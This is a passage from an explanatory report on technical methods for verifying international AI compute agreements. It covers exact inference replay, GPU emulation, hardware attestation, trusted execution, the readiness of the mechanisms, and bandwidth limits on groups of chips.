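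Suppose a verifier counts mismatched tokens, and 2% differ when the operator is honest and 5% differ when it has made a small unauthorised change. In 300 tokens, the verifier expects 6 mismatches if the operator is honest and 15 if it has made the change. If the verifier raises an alarm at 13, it wrongly accuses an honest operator just under 1% of the time and detects the change about three-quarters of the time. With 1,000 tokens and an alarm at 33, both kinds of error fall below 1%. But if an honest operator with an unfamiliar chip also had a 5% mismatch rate, the verifier could not tell the two operators apart by counting mismatches, however many tokens it checked.

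Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the operator saves compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. This version detected 4-bit weights with only two tokens. The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text, so they can't replace the check on tokens.

### Reproducing every bit

Requiring an exact match would leave no tolerance to exploit. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that settles disputes by having others repeat the computation. The paper treats bit-for-bit agreement as essential, because otherwise nobody could tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one.

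Cankaya's experiments suggest that exact replay of inference is more practical than many engineers assume. Using ordinary software on Nvidia GPUs, Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs as long as these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format the service uses;
- the way the operator divides the model among chips;
- the versions of the software;
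- the number of requests in the batch at each step.

Separate A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results, but one major software update changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. Only a few routines for compressed integer weights gave random results, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

Operators already know most of these conditions. The exception is batch size, which changes constantly but can be recorded as one whole number per step. Some developers instead use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced output by about 20%, and DeepSeek's claim that its newer one reduces it very little. Such software makes replay simpler but removes some evidence. With ordinary software, an undeclared request in a batch usually changes the results of the other requests, so a replay can reveal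 it.

The verifier may not need the same GPU that did the work. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one block of a small Qwen model, its output exactly matched that of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the more complicated attention step, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced matrix multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on three generations of Nvidia GPU, in three number formats, without error.

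Because imitation is slow, Cankaya allows for at least ten times as much computation as a normal run. Checking the 3,200 requests within a day would then take about 30 server processors. Cankaya's main text gives the general requirement as tens to hundreds of processors, but under the assumptions in the appendix, the largest check, 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would take about 4,600.

Neither study reproduces a whole training run. Badash and colleagues' method covers the matrix multiplications in training, but not the other steps or the way software combines them. Cankaya studied only inference and notes that some training software adds numbers in a random order, although leading developers already prefer alternatives that avoid this problem. Badash and colleagues mention a 2024 method that makes training reproducible by recording rounding decisions, but the developer has to store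 a great deal of data.

### Chips that the verifier doesn't have

A verifier with only Nvidia GPUs would find it hard to check work from a Google TPU, a Groq chip or a Huawei accelerator. It could run the same model on its GPUs and accept small differences, but it would first need trusted results from the other chip to know how large those differences normally are. Karvonen and colleagues compared only Nvidia GPUs with each other, so their error rates don't apply to comparisons with other chips.

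A verifier could also write a program that imitates the chip, but it would need either the design or a sample to test. Badash and colleagues fed special matrices to Nvidia's GPUs to work out how they add numbers. In one test, they chose a group of large products that cancel out and checked whether the total was the same as when that group was zero. If it was, the chip adds that group together before anything else. Other researchers have profiled AMD's chips in a similar way. But someone would have to repeat the tests for each design, and chips that compute inside their memory cells may need different ones.

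The practical solution is for the operator to lend the verifier some chips. Inspectors should take them at random from the racks, because an operator could otherwise supply chips that behave differently from the installed ones. An agreement could require the loan before an operator uses a new chip design on a large scale. If the operator refused, the verifier would have to rely on statistical comparison. With a tolerance wide enough for an unfamiliar chip, the verifier might also accept output from a model that uses less compute than the reported one.

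### Attestation

With attestation, the verifier relies on a signed statement from the chip instead of repeating the chip's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how this works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then sign a report about its state, and software in a protected part of the server's main processor verifies the report.

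Such a report typically contains the chip's identity, hashes of its firmware and settings, and a fresh number from the verifier, as in the location checks. The verifier checks the report's signature with a certificate from the chip's maker, so it has to trust the maker to keep its keys secret and never certify a fake chip. A cloud customer may trust Nvidia to do this, but China might suspect that the US government could pressure the company.

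A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not what the chip is computing, because the same firmware can run almost any program. To attest to a training run, approved software would have to control what the chip runs and record facts about the run, such as the number of operations or a hash of the weights.

### Trusted execution

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. It could help show that models comply with the rules. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two states could agree on the code for a safety test and run it in such an environment, where neither could see the other's secrets. The environment could also confirm that the tested weights are the same as those in use.

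The H100 supports this through a feature Nvidia calls Confidential Computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the feature doesn't yet work for jobs that span several GPUs, which rules out large training runs. The paper takes this from an earlier source, which also said Nvidia had suggested including multi-GPU support in its next generation. That generation, Blackwell, is already in use, so the limit may no longer apply to the newest chips.

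The more lasting problem is that Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other and from the provider's software. They don't protect a GPU from an owner who can physically tamper with it. Intel's SGX, an older system for ordinary processors, had repeated security flaws that could be exploited without physical tampering. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

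Cryptography could in principle replace trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 41 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

### How soon the methods could be ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

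| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Attestation based on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Trusted execution for checking workloads | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| A tamper-proof processor that monitors the chip | Requires R&D |
| Counters for operations, built into the chip | Requires R&D |
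| Training that starts only if several parties approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

The taxonomy concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sounds more optimistic. It finds that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, for analysing confidential records.

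The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues also say that states couldn't verify such rules today. Their "yes" assumes five years of serious effort, whereas the taxonomy's ratings describe the present. Harack and colleagues also deliberately make their task harder, for instance by assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

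The two differ mainly in what they expect states to build. The taxonomy cites an estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Equipment that works with existing chips avoids most of those last 4 years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

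The optimistic forecasts aren't independent. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. None of these works tests a complete system. The experiments by Cankaya and by Badash and colleagues are better evidence of progress. They make replaying inference more credible as a check, but they don't fill the gap in checking training.

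### Retrofitted equipment or built-in controls

Built-in controls would give the verifier the most information. A counter next to the arithmetic units could record operations directly, so the verifier wouldn't have to infer them from power or traffic. The circuits would also be small. The taxonomy describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The H100 already has counters for operations, but its maker designed them for debugging, and the taxonomy describes them as the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

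Trusting the supplier is a bigger obstacle than cost, because one hidden change at the factory could affect every chip of that type. Millions of accelerators without such controls would also remain in use for years. Each specialised chip design would need its own version of the controls, and the chip's maker would have to cooperate.

Retrofitted equipment works better than built-in controls for existing and unusual chips, and each side can supply and inspect its own part of it. But it needs guards or tamper-proof enclosures at every site, as well as the trusted cluster for analysis. It also captures less data, because some data never leaves the chip. Retrofitting is still the more realistic choice for an agreement that has to work within about five years, since built-in controls couldn't cover most of the installed chips by then.

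Some retrofitted equipment could limit what chips can do instead of only observing them. Scher and Thiergart propose putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a connection to the outside that is fast enough to send users their answers but too slow to share the work of training. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 200 bytes, the group needs to send about 51 megabytes per second. At that speed, sending one set of 16-bit adjustments to a model's 405 billion parameters out of the group would take more than four hours, while a training step on a large cluster takes seconds.

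The limit is less effective for smaller models and for training methods that communicate rarely. At 51 megabytes per second, sending a set of adjustments for a model with 10 billion parameters would take about six and a half minutes. The machines in INTELLECT-1, a project mentioned in the taxonomy, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so the limit would hardly slow that kind of training.
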